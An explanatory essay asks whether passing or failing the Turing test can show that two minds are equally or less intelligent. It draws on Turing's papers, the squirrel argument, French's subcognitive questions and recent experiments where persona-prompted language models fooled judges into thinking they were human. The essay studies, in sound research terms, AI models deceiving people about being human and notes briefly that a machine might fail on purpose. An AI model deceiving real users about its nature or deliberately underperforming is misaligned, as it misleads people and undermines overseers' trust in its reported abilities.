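# Can the Turing test show that two minds are equally intelligent?

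## What did Turing propose, and what would equal intelligence mean?

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, one human and one machine, each trying to convince the judge that it is the human. If the judge cannot reliably pick out the human, the machine passes. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork of computer science, proposed the test in 1950 under the name of the imitation game. Philosophers have argued about it ever since, mostly about whether a machine that passes can think. Turing did not write the rules to answer the separate question of whether a machine that passes is as intelligent as the human it played against, or whether one that fails is less intelligent.

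### The game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with a game played by three people. A man (player A) and a woman (player B) sit out of sight of a judge, whom Turing called the interrogator. The judge knows them only as X and Y and questions each of them to work out which is the woman. The man tries to make the judge choose wrongly, for example by inventing a hairstyle when asked how long his hair is. The woman tries to help the judge, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can insist that she is the woman, but this doesn't help because the man can type the same words.

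Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the judge will go wrong as often as before. Taken literally, this means the machine has to pass for a woman, and a few scholars read it that way. The more common reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* defends, is that the machine has to pass for a human being and the other player may be of either sex. A few pages later, Turing gives player B's part to a man, which favors this reading.

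The players type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, a device that sends typed text down a wire, because Turing wanted to separate a person's physical abilities from their intellectual ones. He thought it would be silly to mark a machine down for its looks, or a man for being slower than an aeroplane. The questions can still cover a very wide range. In his example, the judge asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge (the player declines, claiming never to have been good at poetry), the sum of two five-digit numbers, and a move in a chess endgame. When someone asked him on the radio in 1952 what the judge was allowed to ask, he answered "Anything", according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

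### A forecast that people mistook for a rule

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, people would be able to program computers to play the game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He expected these computers to have about a billion binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage.

Those numbers describe what Turing expected of computers around the year 2000. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a personal version of the imitation game, points out that they are part of his prediction, not his criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges as settings that a tester can adjust, so the test could be a good one even if the forecast was badly wrong. Turing was far more cautious about a game with unlimited questioning. In the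 1952 broadcast, he said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine succeeded at it.

Competition organisers nevertheless used the prediction as a pass mark in 2014, when they announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test because it had fooled 33% of the judges. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) object that the organisers mistook a forecast for a scoring rule.

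### A criterion without a definition

Turing opened his paper with the question "Can machines think?" He wrote that defining the words by their common use would lead to answering the question with an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He called the question too meaningless to deserve discussion and instead asked whether there are imaginable digital computers that would do well in the imitation game.

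Many later writers credit Turing with an operational definition of thinking, one that defines a thing by a procedure for detecting it. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, finds no evidence for this in the text. Turing spoke of a "criterion". In the 1952 broadcast he said that he did not want to give a definition and saw no need to agree on one. He wanted to separate the properties of a brain that matter to the discussion from those that do not, such as its resemblance to cold porridge.

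The distinction between a definition and a criterion matters because a definition must give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, while a criterion needs to be only one of these. A condition is *sufficient* for something if meeting it guarantees the thing, and *necessary* if the thing cannot occur without it. Copeland's example is breathing. Breathing unaided is sufficient for being alive, but it is not necessary, since a patient on a ventilator is alive too, so it cannot serve as a definition of "alive".

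Turing never claimed that success in the game was necessary for thinking. He granted that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would give itself away, much as a man pretending to be a machine would be exposed by his arithmetic. Whether success is sufficient is harder to say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a strict reading, on which it is logically impossible for an unintelligent thing to pass, and a looser one, on which passing raises the probability that the thing is intelligent. The looser reading seems to fit better with both Turing's talk of chances and any experiment that someone could run. On this reading, the strength of the evidence depends on how the game went. Success in many long games against skilled judges is strong evidence of intelligence, while success in one lucky five-minute chat is very weak evidence.

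### What counts as a pass

Turing's 1950 game is a three-party test, in which a judge talks to a human and a machine at once and decides which is the human. In the radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), Turing described a two-party test, in which a jury repeatedly questions a single hidden player, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man. To succeed, the machine has to fool a considerable proportion of the jury. Modern experimenters have used both forms.

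Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, give two reasons to think the three-party test is harder for the machine than the two-party test. First, the judge can compare the machine with a real person rather than with a mental picture of how people type. Second, the judge knows that exactly one player is human. In the two-party test, a trusting judge can call every player human, which gives every machine a high score.

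The forms also need different pass marks. In a three-party test, the natural measure is the machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. A judge who guessed at random would give it 50%. In a two-party test, the meaning of 50% is much less clear. *Who are you?* cites an earlier experiment in which judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of its games, well short of the 66% for actual humans.

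Even within the three-party form, people who say that a machine "passed" may be using any of three standards. The most lenient is a win rate of 30%, the number in Turing's forecast. Jones and Bergen require that the judges do no better than chance, so that the win rate is not significantly below 50%. Temtsin and colleagues follow Turing's original wording, which requires the machine to fool the judge as often as the man does in the man-woman game. They ran that game 37 times, and judges identified the players correctly in 43% of the games, so the men fooled them in 57%. A machine with a win rate of 40% over several hundred games would pass by the first standard and fail by the second. It would probably fail by the third as well, though the 57% is a rough figure because it comes from only 37 games. Temtsin and colleagues could not distinguish their judges' 43% from guessing. They prefer the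 man-woman standard because it is Turing's, and admit that there is no purely statistical reason to choose it over chance.

A machine passes the chance standard when experimenters fail to show that judges do better than guessing, so the result depends partly on the number of games. If judges are right 70% of the time, the machine passes in a ten-game experiment, because someone who guesses will do at least that well about one time in six, but it fails in a hundred-game experiment, where the odds of guessing that well are below one in ten thousand. A machine could also pass because the judges weren't trying. Jones and Bergen guarded against this by including ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that runs on simple rules. Its win rate was 23%, so the judges could evidently spot a weak impostor. Below, "pass" means meeting the chance standard unless a study sets another.

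### Four claims that people run together

Shieber (2004), introducing a collection of writings on the test, notes that Turing used "think" and "be intelligent" as if they were synonyms. In ordinary speech they are not. A father who calls his son intelligent usually means something more than that the boy is capable of thought. Shieber follows Turing and uses "intelligent" for the capacity to think, leaving aside how smart anyone is. That is a perfectly good convention for Turing's question, but it invites trouble when someone reads "the machine is intelligent" and hears "the machine is as intelligent as we are". At least four claims are in circulation:

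1. The machine is intelligent, in the sense that it can think at all.
2. The machine is as intelligent as a human.
3. The machine is less intelligent than a human.
4. The machine thinks as a human does, by the same kind of process.

Whether two minds can think, whether they are equally able, and whether they work in the same way are separate questions. A six-year-old can think, but nobody concludes from this that she is her teacher's equal. Two chess players may draw every game they play against each other even though one calculates long sequences of moves and the other relies on a feel for the position. Two pupils may do long division in exactly the same way, yet one gets it right far more often.

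Turing proposed the imitation game to replace the question of whether machines can think at all. He did discuss degrees of intelligence when he answered an objection from mathematical logic, writing that some people might be cleverer than any given machine, but other machines might be cleverer again. He did not propose using the game to make such comparisons, and it is hard to see how he could have, since the judge only identifies which player is the machine and does not rank the players' intelligence.

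### Indistinguishable and equal

The judge's verdict in the man-woman game does not measure relative intelligence, and replacing the man with a machine does not change that. Nobody concludes that the man is less intelligent than the woman if the judge spots him, or that the two are equally intelligent if he fools the judge. Fooling the judge shows that he knows enough about how women talk and live to keep up a pretence for the length of the game. That surely takes some intelligence, but he might still be much more or much less intelligent than the woman.

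Shieber explains the logic of the test by comparing it to measuring a metre. To find out whether a rod is a metre long, you can hold it against something known to be a metre long and see whether the two are indistinguishable in length. The comparison is helpful partly because it fails in one respect. Everyone agrees that length is the property to compare in rods, but people dispute whether the judge should compare minds by their typed conversation.

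Even for rods, "I can't tell them apart" is a weaker claim than "they are equal". If an observer can't see differences of less than a centimetre, and three rods measure 100, 100.7 and 101.4 centimetres, the middle rod will look the same length as each of the others, but the shortest and longest will visibly differ. Equality doesn't work this way, because two things that are each equal to a third are equal to each other. Whether two things are indistinguishable always depends on the observer and the occasion, so a judge who probes harder may find a difference that a more lenient one missed.

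Unlike rods, the players in the imitation game are trying to look alike. In Turing's specimen dialogue, the player takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, which is a hundred too low. A person who is middling at sums could have typed that, and so could a machine that does a million such sums a second, so the same transcript could come from players with very different abilities at arithmetic. The machine also has to imitate the human but not the other way round, and some recent proposals try to remove this asymmetry by letting any agent play any other.

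Defenders of the test can fairly reply that a player cannot give sound answers to hard questions without some way of producing them. A machine that survives a long and wide-ranging interrogation has therefore shown real abilities, at least up to the level the judge probed. This is evidence of the machine's minimum ability, but showing that two minds are equal would also require evidence of their maximum ability, which the transcript does not provide.

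### A working definition, and a disputed one

A workable definition of intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of circumstances. Two minds are then equally intelligent if they do about equally well across a wide range of both. The Turing test covers one goal, passing for a human, in one kind of circumstance, a typed conversation.

The philosopher Keith Gunderson made a similar complaint about the test in 1964. He argued that thinking involves a range of abilities, and that inferring it from success in one game is like calling a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" because it picks up dust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that conversation is not one narrow skill, because a player needs memory, some arithmetic, a grasp of the rules of games and some knowledge of politics, and repeated games will test all of these. That seems right about the game as Turing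 imagined it, but less convincing about the game as people tend to play it. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, the median game had eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes, which leaves little time to test so many abilities.

The definition counts only results, so anyone who thinks that intelligence depends on how a mind arrives at its answers will find it inadequate. Turing himself may offer a more radical objection. His 1948 report described an early version of the game, in which a poor chess player faces either another poor player or a chess program that a person works through by hand with pencil and paper, and may find it hard to tell which. In the same report he called intelligence an "emotional concept" and said that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation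 of the Turing Test*, takes this to be the idea behind the imitation game, and concludes that for Turing there was no fact about a machine's intelligence independent of how observers respond to it.

If that is correct, "we cannot tell them apart" comes closer to meaning "they are equally intelligent", because there is no hidden quantity for the judge to miss. The two claims still differ, since a judge who mistakes a machine for a human has not been asked which player is more intelligent. The working definition, by contrast, makes intelligence depend on what agents can do, regardless of who is watching, but it needs a way to weigh goals against each other when each agent is better at some of them.

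## Does failing the test show that a mind is less intelligent?

A person who had to pass as a squirrel, with squirrels for judges, would fail, and hardly anyone would conclude that squirrels are more intelligent than people. Yet when a machine fails to pass as a human, it is tempting to conclude that the machine is less intelligent than we are. Set out in steps, the squirrel argument against that inference runs as follows:

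1. A human who tried to pass as a squirrel before squirrel judges would fail.
2. Humans are not less intelligent than squirrels.
3. So a mind can fail to pass as another kind of mind without being less intelligent than minds of that kind.
4. A machine that fails the Turing test has failed to pass as another kind of mind, the human kind.
5. So its failure does not, by itself, show that the machine is less intelligent than humans.

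The argument is a counterexample to the general rule that whoever can't pass as an X is less intelligent than an X. It doesn't show that any machine is as intelligent as a human. A chatbot that fails the test may well be far less intelligent than its judge, but anyone who thinks so needs a reason other than that failure. The second premise is only that humans are not less intelligent than squirrels, so even someone who thinks the two are good at such different things that no ranking makes sense can accept it.

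Some people judge artificial intelligence by its failure to imitate humans. In The Atlantic in 1994, Frederick Allen called traditional artificial intelligence a backwater and complained that nobody had designed a program that could converse convincingly on a single subject. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes and Ford quote him to show how bad a flourishing field looks when people measure it by Turing's game. They also argue, much as in the squirrel argument, that a dog would never win an imitation game even though dogs plainly have cognition.

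### Can squirrels judge?

A better judge would not help the human pass as a squirrel. Squirrels would make terrible judges, because they can't ask questions and nobody can explain to them that one of the two animals in front of them may be an impostor. If anything, this gives the human a better chance. A zoologist who had watched squirrels for thirty years would spot the human at a glance.

Squirrels do respond to some fakes. In *Wild tree squirrels respond with multisensory enhancement to conspecific robot alarm behaviour*, Partan, Larco and Owens (2009) presented wild eastern grey squirrels with a robotic squirrel that could give the sound of an alarm, the movements, or both. The squirrels responded to the robot, and they responded more strongly when they could both see and hear the alarm than when they could only see it or only hear it. Biologists had already used robots successfully with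 wild amphibians, reptiles and birds.

The experimenters measured a response to an alarm, so this was not a Turing test for squirrels. A squirrel can react to an alarm without concluding that another squirrel raised it, and it probably loses less by reacting to a false alarm than by ignoring a real one. The stronger response to sight and sound together also does not mean that the full display was wholly convincing. Partan (2013), in *Ten unanswered questions in multimodal communication*, calls a response to a combined signal enhanced if it exceeds the response to each part, even if it is less than their sum.

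Still, the robot poses a problem for ranking minds by how well they pass. It has almost no intelligence, yet squirrels reacted to its alarms. A person imitating a squirrel would presumably do worse, so this ranking would place the robot above the people who built it.

A defender of imitation tests can reply that people studied how squirrels raise an alarm and built a device that reproduces it, and that no squirrel will ever do the same for humans. This reply seems largely right, because if players may prepare for years and use any tools they can make, the more intelligent player probably does tend to become the better imitator. So the first premise has to be about an unaided human with ordinary knowledge of squirrels, and failing after long preparation is stronger evidence of lower intelligence than failing on the spot.

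### Playing by the squirrels' rules

The human in the squirrel game has no tail and weighs a hundred times as much as a squirrel. Turing had the players type so that physical differences would not count, and it is fair to object that someone who can't imitate a squirrel's body may still be able to imitate its mind. A fairer game would give the human remote control of a perfect artificial squirrel. The judges would then see only its choices, such as where it buries a nut, whether it comes back to move it, and when it runs.

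No such squirrel exists, but a student game at Berkeley comes close to testing the choices. According to an article in Atlas Obscura, Mikel Maria Delgado, who was studying the campus's fox squirrels for her doctorate, had students hide caches of plastic eggs. Fifteen minutes later, the students collected as many eggs as they could. They were allowed to steal from each other's caches, as squirrels do. Delgado said people are "pretty bad at it", and most of the students couldn't remember where they had hidden their own eggs.

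Squirrels bury about 10,000 nuts a year, may leave them for months, and may dig up and rebury the same nut as many as five times. When another animal is watching, a squirrel may pretend to bury a nut by digging a hole, patting down the earth and scraping grass over it, and then bury the nut somewhere else. A human steering the artificial squirrel would have to do all this through the winter, and would probably give himself away by losing his food.

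The egg game is weak evidence. The article gives no scores, and no squirrel hunted for eggs under the same rules. The students were beginners, while a squirrel that is bad at this may starve. The game also measured how well people do a squirrel's work, and a person who does it badly could still perform just like a mediocre squirrel. But the game does suggest that a human would still fail if the test left out the body, because the students had trouble with memory, which is as mental as anything the Turing test covers.

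Someone might now say that the students' failure shows a real lack of ability, so perhaps the inference from failure to lesser intelligence was sound all along. It was sound for one ability. The students were worse at remembering caches than squirrels seem to be, and that counts against them under the working definition of intelligence, but only as one kind of goal among very many. Steve Sullivan, an urban ecologist at the Chicago Academy of Sciences, remarks in the same article that every other species would do pathetically on an IQ test written for a seven-year-old. (Researchers have tried to design tests that are fair to several species, which is a separate undertaking from imitation.)

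### Does language reach further into a mind?

A better objection to the squirrel argument is that human conversation draws on a far wider range of abilities than squirrel behaviour does. Turing thought that questions and answers could bring in almost any field of human endeavour. A judge can ask a player to plan a journey, find the flaw in an argument or explain a joke. A player who can't do any of these things lacks far more than one who only can't bury nuts, and a squirrel judge can't test such a wide range of abilities.

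This does weaken the analogy. Conversation can expose gaps in reasoning that imitating a squirrel would not, so failing a conversation test may be much more informative than failing a squirrel test. But conversation also exposes a great deal that has little to do with intelligence.

The psychologist Robert French made the most thorough case that failing the test does not show that a mind is less intelligent. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he agrees with the claim he attributes to Turing, that anything that passes must be intelligent. But he objects that the test is so sensitive to human peculiarities that only something that has lived a human life could pass. His evidence is a set of questions he calls *subcognitive*, meaning that the answers depend on unconscious associations that a person builds up over a lifetime.

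One of his examples uses a standard experiment in psychology. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". The day before the test, the judge times a group of ordinary people on a list of such words. During the test, she gives both players the same list and picks the player whose times are closer to the group's average as the human. A machine can easily slow itself down, but it has to know how much to slow down for each pair of words.

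A critic may reply that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence and that the judge shouldn't be allowed to use them. French therefore offers questions that don't rely on reaction times. The judge asks the players to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a Kellogg's breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. Most English speakers will find the cereal name awful, because it sounds like "ugh", "blob" and "bog", and the bear's name rather sweet, because "Flugly" also brings to mind "snugly" and "cuddly". The player can't look these words up, because they aren't in any dictionary. The method also works with everyday words. French would rate dry leaves 4 out of 10 as hiding places because children jump into piles of them, which no definition of dry leaves mentions. After fifty or a hundred such questions, he thinks, the player whose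 ratings are closer to those of the people polled will almost certainly be the human.

French doesn't think a rule could keep these questions out. A judge testing for intelligence will want to ask about categories and analogies, and the answers draw on the same associations. Banning every question that draws on them would leave only questions like "What is the capital of France?"

French also argues that the associations reflect the body, so typing does not hide it. A being exactly like us except that its eyes were on its knees would experience cycling, crowded corridors and long trousers very differently, and its associations with them would differ from ours. A judge could in principle detect this through text, but nobody thinks that the position of the eyes matters to intelligence. French made this the main point of *Peeking behind the screen* (2000): subcognitive questions can reveal physical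 differences between the players as well as differences in how they think. If he is right, the objection that the squirrel game tests bodies while the Turing test tests minds is much weaker, because the difference is one of degree.

French assumes that the judge, the human player and the people polled all come from the same culture. Without that assumption, the squirrel argument can be made about humans. Someone who grew up in rural Mongolia and learned excellent English at university might rate "Flugblogs" very differently from a panel of Americans. If she had to convince a judge using French's questionnaire that she was American, she could easily fail, and nobody would think her less intelligent than the panel. This version of the argument is harder to reject because she and the panel belong to the same species and share a language.

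French's prediction that no machine could pass without having lived a human life now looks weaker than it did in 1990. Jones and Bergen found that programs with no body have passed short conversational tests, though these were easier than the test French had in mind because the judges had not polled people for ratings beforehand. French considered surveying people and programming their answers into the machine, but rejected the idea because there is no end to the words one could invent. Large language models, which are programs trained to produce text, learn from vast amounts of writing by people with bodies and childhoods, and may pick up many of their associations second-hand. French's argument about failure doesn't depend on his prediction. If a machine did fail because it misjudged a cereal name, the judge would learn that it was not human but very little about how well it could reason.

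### Seagulls, pigeons and aeroplanes

French introduces his argument with a parable about a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals anyone knows. Two philosophers there try to define flying and give up, because each definition either counts pebbles or smoke as flying or relies on feathers, which penguins also have. They settle instead on a test with two radar screens, one tracking a real seagull and the other tracking a machine that someone claims can fly. The philosophers may run any experiment they like, but they may watch only the screens. The machine counts as flying if they can never tell which is which.

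The test rightly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jets, bats, beetles and hummingbirds, and perhaps even seagulls from other islands. The philosophers know this and have agreed to draw no conclusion when something fails. That policy is sensible, but it means they learn little from a failure. A jet and a soap bubble get the same result, although a jet can cross an ocean. The philosophers can't say which of the two came closer to flying, and French complains that the Turing test has the same defect. People ordinarily think that intelligence comes in degrees, with spiders below sparrows, sparrows below dogs and eight-year-olds below adults, but a pass or a failure doesn't reflect those degrees.

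A machine's win rate does come in degrees, but it measures how convincing the machine is as a player, not how intelligent it is. Similarly, a jet would do better in the Seagull Test if it flew a little more like a gull, though this would probably make it a worse jet.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence made famous a joke about aeronautical engineers who set out to build machines that could fool pigeons. Nelson (2010) sums it up in *Testing the Turing Test* by saying that nobody who just wants to fly needs to convince the pigeons. Hayes and Ford describe how inventors spent centuries copying wings, feathers and beaks, which made sense while nobody knew how birds flew, because the beak might have mattered. Progress came when engineers such as the Wright brothers split flight into separate problems, such as lift and stability, and solved them with box kites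 and vertical fins. Aeroplanes now fly at three times the speed of sound, but Hayes and Ford doubt that one will ever land on the branch of a tree. They expect thinking machines to be well ahead of people in some ways and oddly inept in others, and either difference would make such a machine fail the Turing test.

The comparison with flight is weak in one respect. Engineers can dismiss the pigeons' opinion because they have an independent account of flight, and anyone can see that a jet is in the air. Intelligence has no such agreed account, as French admits when he says that the field may need a theory of intelligence more than a test. Until there is such a theory, a defender of the Turing test can say that the island philosophers did the best they could with what they knew, and that a machine that passed their test really would fly. But this defence gives no reason to think that a machine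 that failed the test can't fly.

### The game turned round

Turing treated passing his test as evidence of intelligence, but didn't treat failing as evidence against it. He thought it a very strong objection that poor arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine, but replied that this need not trouble us if someone can nevertheless build a machine that plays the imitation game satisfactorily. Edmonds and Gershenson likewise say that a person with influenza or an alien whose language we don't know might fail, but that it would be hard to deny that something that passes is intelligent.

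Turing's reply was enough for his purpose, since he wanted to know whether any imaginable computer could do well, but it doesn't help someone compare a particular machine that has failed with a particular person. To make that comparison, it helps to consider why the man in Turing's example fails. He knows what a machine would do with two large numbers and could do the same given a pencil and enough time, but he is too slow and makes mistakes.

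Turing also wrote in the 1950 paper that a digital computer can mimic any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states, so well that a judge couldn't tell the two apart. To do this, the computer needs enough storage, enough speed, and a new program for each machine it mimics. Too little storage or speed limits what the computer can do at all. Lacking a program is more like not knowing the target, and a computer that lacks one may be far more powerful than the machine it fails to mimic. The human who can't pass as a squirrel lacks something like the program, while the man who can't pass as a calculator is too slow and really is worse at arithmetic.

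In Turing's 1948 chess game, the judge and the hidden human are both poor players, and the human and the machine were much harder to tell apart. The machine was a "paper machine", Turing's name for a set of rules that a person works through by hand. He advised that this person be both a mathematician and a chess player, so that the machine would move fairly fast. He noted that he had done a less tidy form of the experiment himself.

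In *Turing's First Imitation Game*, Temtsin and Bartneck (2026) read this as a game in which a human approximates a machine. Turing remarks in the same report that a man approximates a machine only when he is concentrating and shutting out distractions, which is what chess demands of him. Temtsin and Bartneck also cite research showing that weak players rely more on searching through possible moves, while strong players rely more on recognising familiar positions. They argue that Turing's choice of a poor player gave him someone whose thinking would resemble the machine's search.

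This is ingenious, though Turing may have had a simpler reason. His paper machine played what he called "a not very bad game", and a strong player would have stood out by winning. Either way, the human player just plays chess, without pretending to be anything, and the judge still has trouble telling him from a set of rules on paper. If the same judge set long multiplications instead, and the other player were a modern computer, the man would be exposed at once. He is equally intelligent in both games. The results differ because of how much the judge can see, and whether that includes something at which the two players differ.

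### What a failure can still show

A few people have proposed using imitation to compare minds directly. *What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026) defines one agent as at least as intelligent as another if it can imitate the other so well that the other can't tell it from one of its own kind. Under this definition, an agent that fails to imitate another is less intelligent only if the other can imitate it. Humans and squirrels can't pass as each other, so the definition doesn't rank them. If a machine fails to pass as a human, we can't rank it below humans without also checking whether a human could pass as the machine.

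Failing the test is some evidence that a machine is less intelligent than humans, but how strong it is depends on how often machines that are at least as intelligent fail too. Suppose there are 200 machines, half of them less intelligent than humans and half at least as intelligent. If 95 of the less intelligent ones fail, and 90 of the others also fail because they are built so differently from us, then a machine that fails has a 51% chance of being less intelligent, barely more than the 50% chance it had before the test. If only 30 of the others fail, the chance rises to 76%. The squirrel argument gives reasons to expect the first situation, in which nearly everything unlike us fails whatever its abilities. Those who take failures seriously must think the second is closer to the truth for the machines they have in mind.

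Failing the test may show that some machines are less intelligent. The human in the squirrel game has never lived as a squirrel or read anything written by one, but a large language model has processed more human writing than any person could read in a lifetime. If such a model tries to pass and a judge still spots it easily, the failure is due less to ignorance of what it is imitating, and more to some lack of ability, than the human's failure is.

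For failure to show that a player is less intelligent, the player must also have been trying to pass. A writer for Nautilus who spent months defending a bird feeder noticed that squirrels tried less hard to raid it in the autumn, when acorns covered the ground. She would not claim to be smarter than a squirrel until she knew that they were really trying. A machine may likewise fail because it was not instructed to pass, or it may fail on purpose.

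If a player tried to pass and knew its target, what its failure shows depends on what gave it away, because a judge can catch a player for being too good. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, mention a human who failed a Turing test because, as a judge explained, "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". Hayes and Ford describe a woman, perhaps the same one, whom some judges in the Loebner competition, a contest for chatbots, took for a machine because she wrote long, well-composed paragraphs. Cowen and Dawson (2009), in *What does the Turing test really mean?*, ask how many human beings, Turing included, could pass. A failure like the Shakespeare expert's is evidence of more ability than the judge expected, and a machine that multiplies too quickly fails for a similar reason.

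Other giveaways show a gap that matters little. Hayes and Ford cite studies by the linguist Robin Lakoff in which American women used a wider range of colour words than men. A man playing the woman's part who calls a scarlet dress red may lose the game because of that word, though he could learn the difference between scarlet and crimson in a minute. Hayes and Ford reckon that a man who seemed unfeminine in a tenth of what he said would almost always fail, so a player can lose while getting nearly everything right.

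A judge may also catch a player because it can't do something that almost any human can. It may lose track of what the judge said two messages ago, contradict itself without noticing, or give a fluent answer to a question that makes no sense. If a player keeps making the same kind of mistake while trying to avoid it, it probably lacks an ability that almost all humans have, whether or not it ever passes the test. The experimenter could also find this out without having the player pose as a human, by giving the player and some humans the same task and comparing their scores.

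## When machines have passed, what were the judges measuring?

Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian teenager, "passed" in 2014 largely because the pass mark was only 30%. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes a chat with the program. When he asked whether it read The New Yorker, it answered that it read so many books that it couldn't remember which ones. When he told it that it reminded him of Sarah Palin, it replied that Sarah was a robot. Marcus cites an account of a 2012 contest that attributed the program's success to ploys like these: changing the subject, asking questions and making the occasional joke. The role of a foreign teenager suits such a program because people don't expect one to know much or write perfect English.

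Other programs had scored above 30% before. A blog post by rfmcdonald mentions PC Therapist, which convinced five out of ten judges in a 1991 competition, and Cleverbot, which scored nearly 60% in a 2011 demonstration. More recently, over 1.5 million people played an online game in which they chatted for two minutes with either a human or a language model. *Who are you?* reports that players mistook the model for a human in 40% of their chats with models. That would have passed in Goostman's contest, although the players identified their partners correctly in 68% of all games.

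### The San Diego experiments

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) is the journal version of a 2025 preprint. It reports the same win rates and adds a third experiment with longer games. Jones and Bergen preregistered all three experiments, meaning they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data.

The first two experiments involved 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 online workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight games, four as the judge and four as the hidden human. The judge had two chat windows, one with a human and one with a machine, and up to five minutes to question both. The machine's replies were delayed according to the length of the messages, so that it wouldn't seem impossibly fast. The judge then picked the human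 and typed a reason. The two experiments produced 1,023 games in total.

The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and its older GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. Each language model received one of two prompts. The minimal prompt stated that the model was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also included background, such as recent news and the instructions given to the human players. The persona prompt also gave the model a character to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts on seven models beforehand and kept the combinations that worked best.

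These are the win rates that Jones and Bergen report, with the longer games in the last column:

| Machine and prompt | Undergraduates, 5 min | Online workers, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Online workers, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
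| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 both passed with the undergraduates and the online workers, and both groups chose GPT-4.5 over the real human significantly more often than chance. With the minimal prompt, the undergraduates easily identified both models. The online workers did not do significantly better than chance against either, so strictly speaking both models passed with them. But GPT-4.5 played only 76 of those games and won 32. At the same rate over twice as many games, it would have failed.

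### A tie between ELIZA and GPT-4o

ELIZA won 31 of its 133 games and GPT-4o won 27 of 125. The gap could easily be due to chance, so if the win rate measured intelligence, the two programs would be about equally intelligent. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the mid-1960s, looks for keywords in the user's message and fits them into a template. If the user types "I am worried about my exam", it may ask how long they have been worried about their exam. ELIZA has no information about exams, while GPT-4o can explain the exam question, translate it and write a program to solve it.

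People have long given ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot, more credit than it deserves. In Communications of the ACM, an acquaintance recalls Weizenbaum's shock that a short exposure to such a simple program could produce delusions in normal people. The tendency to attribute human qualities to simple programs is now called the ELIZA effect. Peter Millican, a philosopher at Oxford, says in the same article that the ease of deceiving people somewhat undermines the Turing test.

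But the ELIZA effect doesn't fully explain the 23%. Many of the judges who picked ELIZA picked it because it was a bad chatbot. One wrote that the player was sarcastic, and another didn't think an AI would be so rude. These judges seem to have expected a machine to be polite and helpful, as ChatGPT is, so a program that kept answering with irritating questions struck them as human. GPT-4o presumably lost because it sounded like the AI they knew.

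Turing might not have been troubled by the tie, since both programs failed and he offered success as a criterion, not a way to rank losing machines by their scores. GPT-4o also had only the minimal prompt. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used a two-party test, in which judges took ELIZA for a human 22% of the time and GPT-4 with a persona prompt 54% of the time. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-4o reached 77%. This suggests that GPT-4o tied with ELIZA because of its instructions rather than because it had reached its limit, though two-party scores run higher, so the 77% doesn't show what it would have scored in the three-party test.

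### The same model with different instructions

The tie only concerns machines that failed. GPT-4.5's results are a bigger problem for anyone who takes a pass as a measure of intelligence. The model won 36% of its games with the minimal prompt and 73% with the persona prompt, though its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same in both conditions. The difference came from a paragraph about slang and shyness, so the win rate did not measure the model's intelligence.

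Marcus notes that the language model lost to ELIZA without coaching, and concludes that success in the test still depends largely on tricks. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, whose rules a human wrote. They add that a language model with no prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. They also argue that developers could train the persona into the model instead of prompting for it, and doubt that anyone would then draw a different conclusion. This is a good defence of the claim that the models passed. But it doesn't make the win rate a measure of intelligence, because the same model got very different scores with and without coaching, and they can't both measure its intelligence.

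But the persona prompt would not have helped ELIZA, because ELIZA can't follow instructions. To benefit from the prompt, a model has to work out how the young person it describes would answer unexpected questions, and stay in character while a judge tries to expose it as a machine. The 73% is therefore evidence that GPT-4.5 already had this ability but mostly failed to use it with the minimal prompt.

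The minimal prompt told GPT-4.5 the goal, but the model did not work out how to reach it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but perhaps lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". If intelligence is defined as the ability to reach goals, this failure counts against GPT-4.5.

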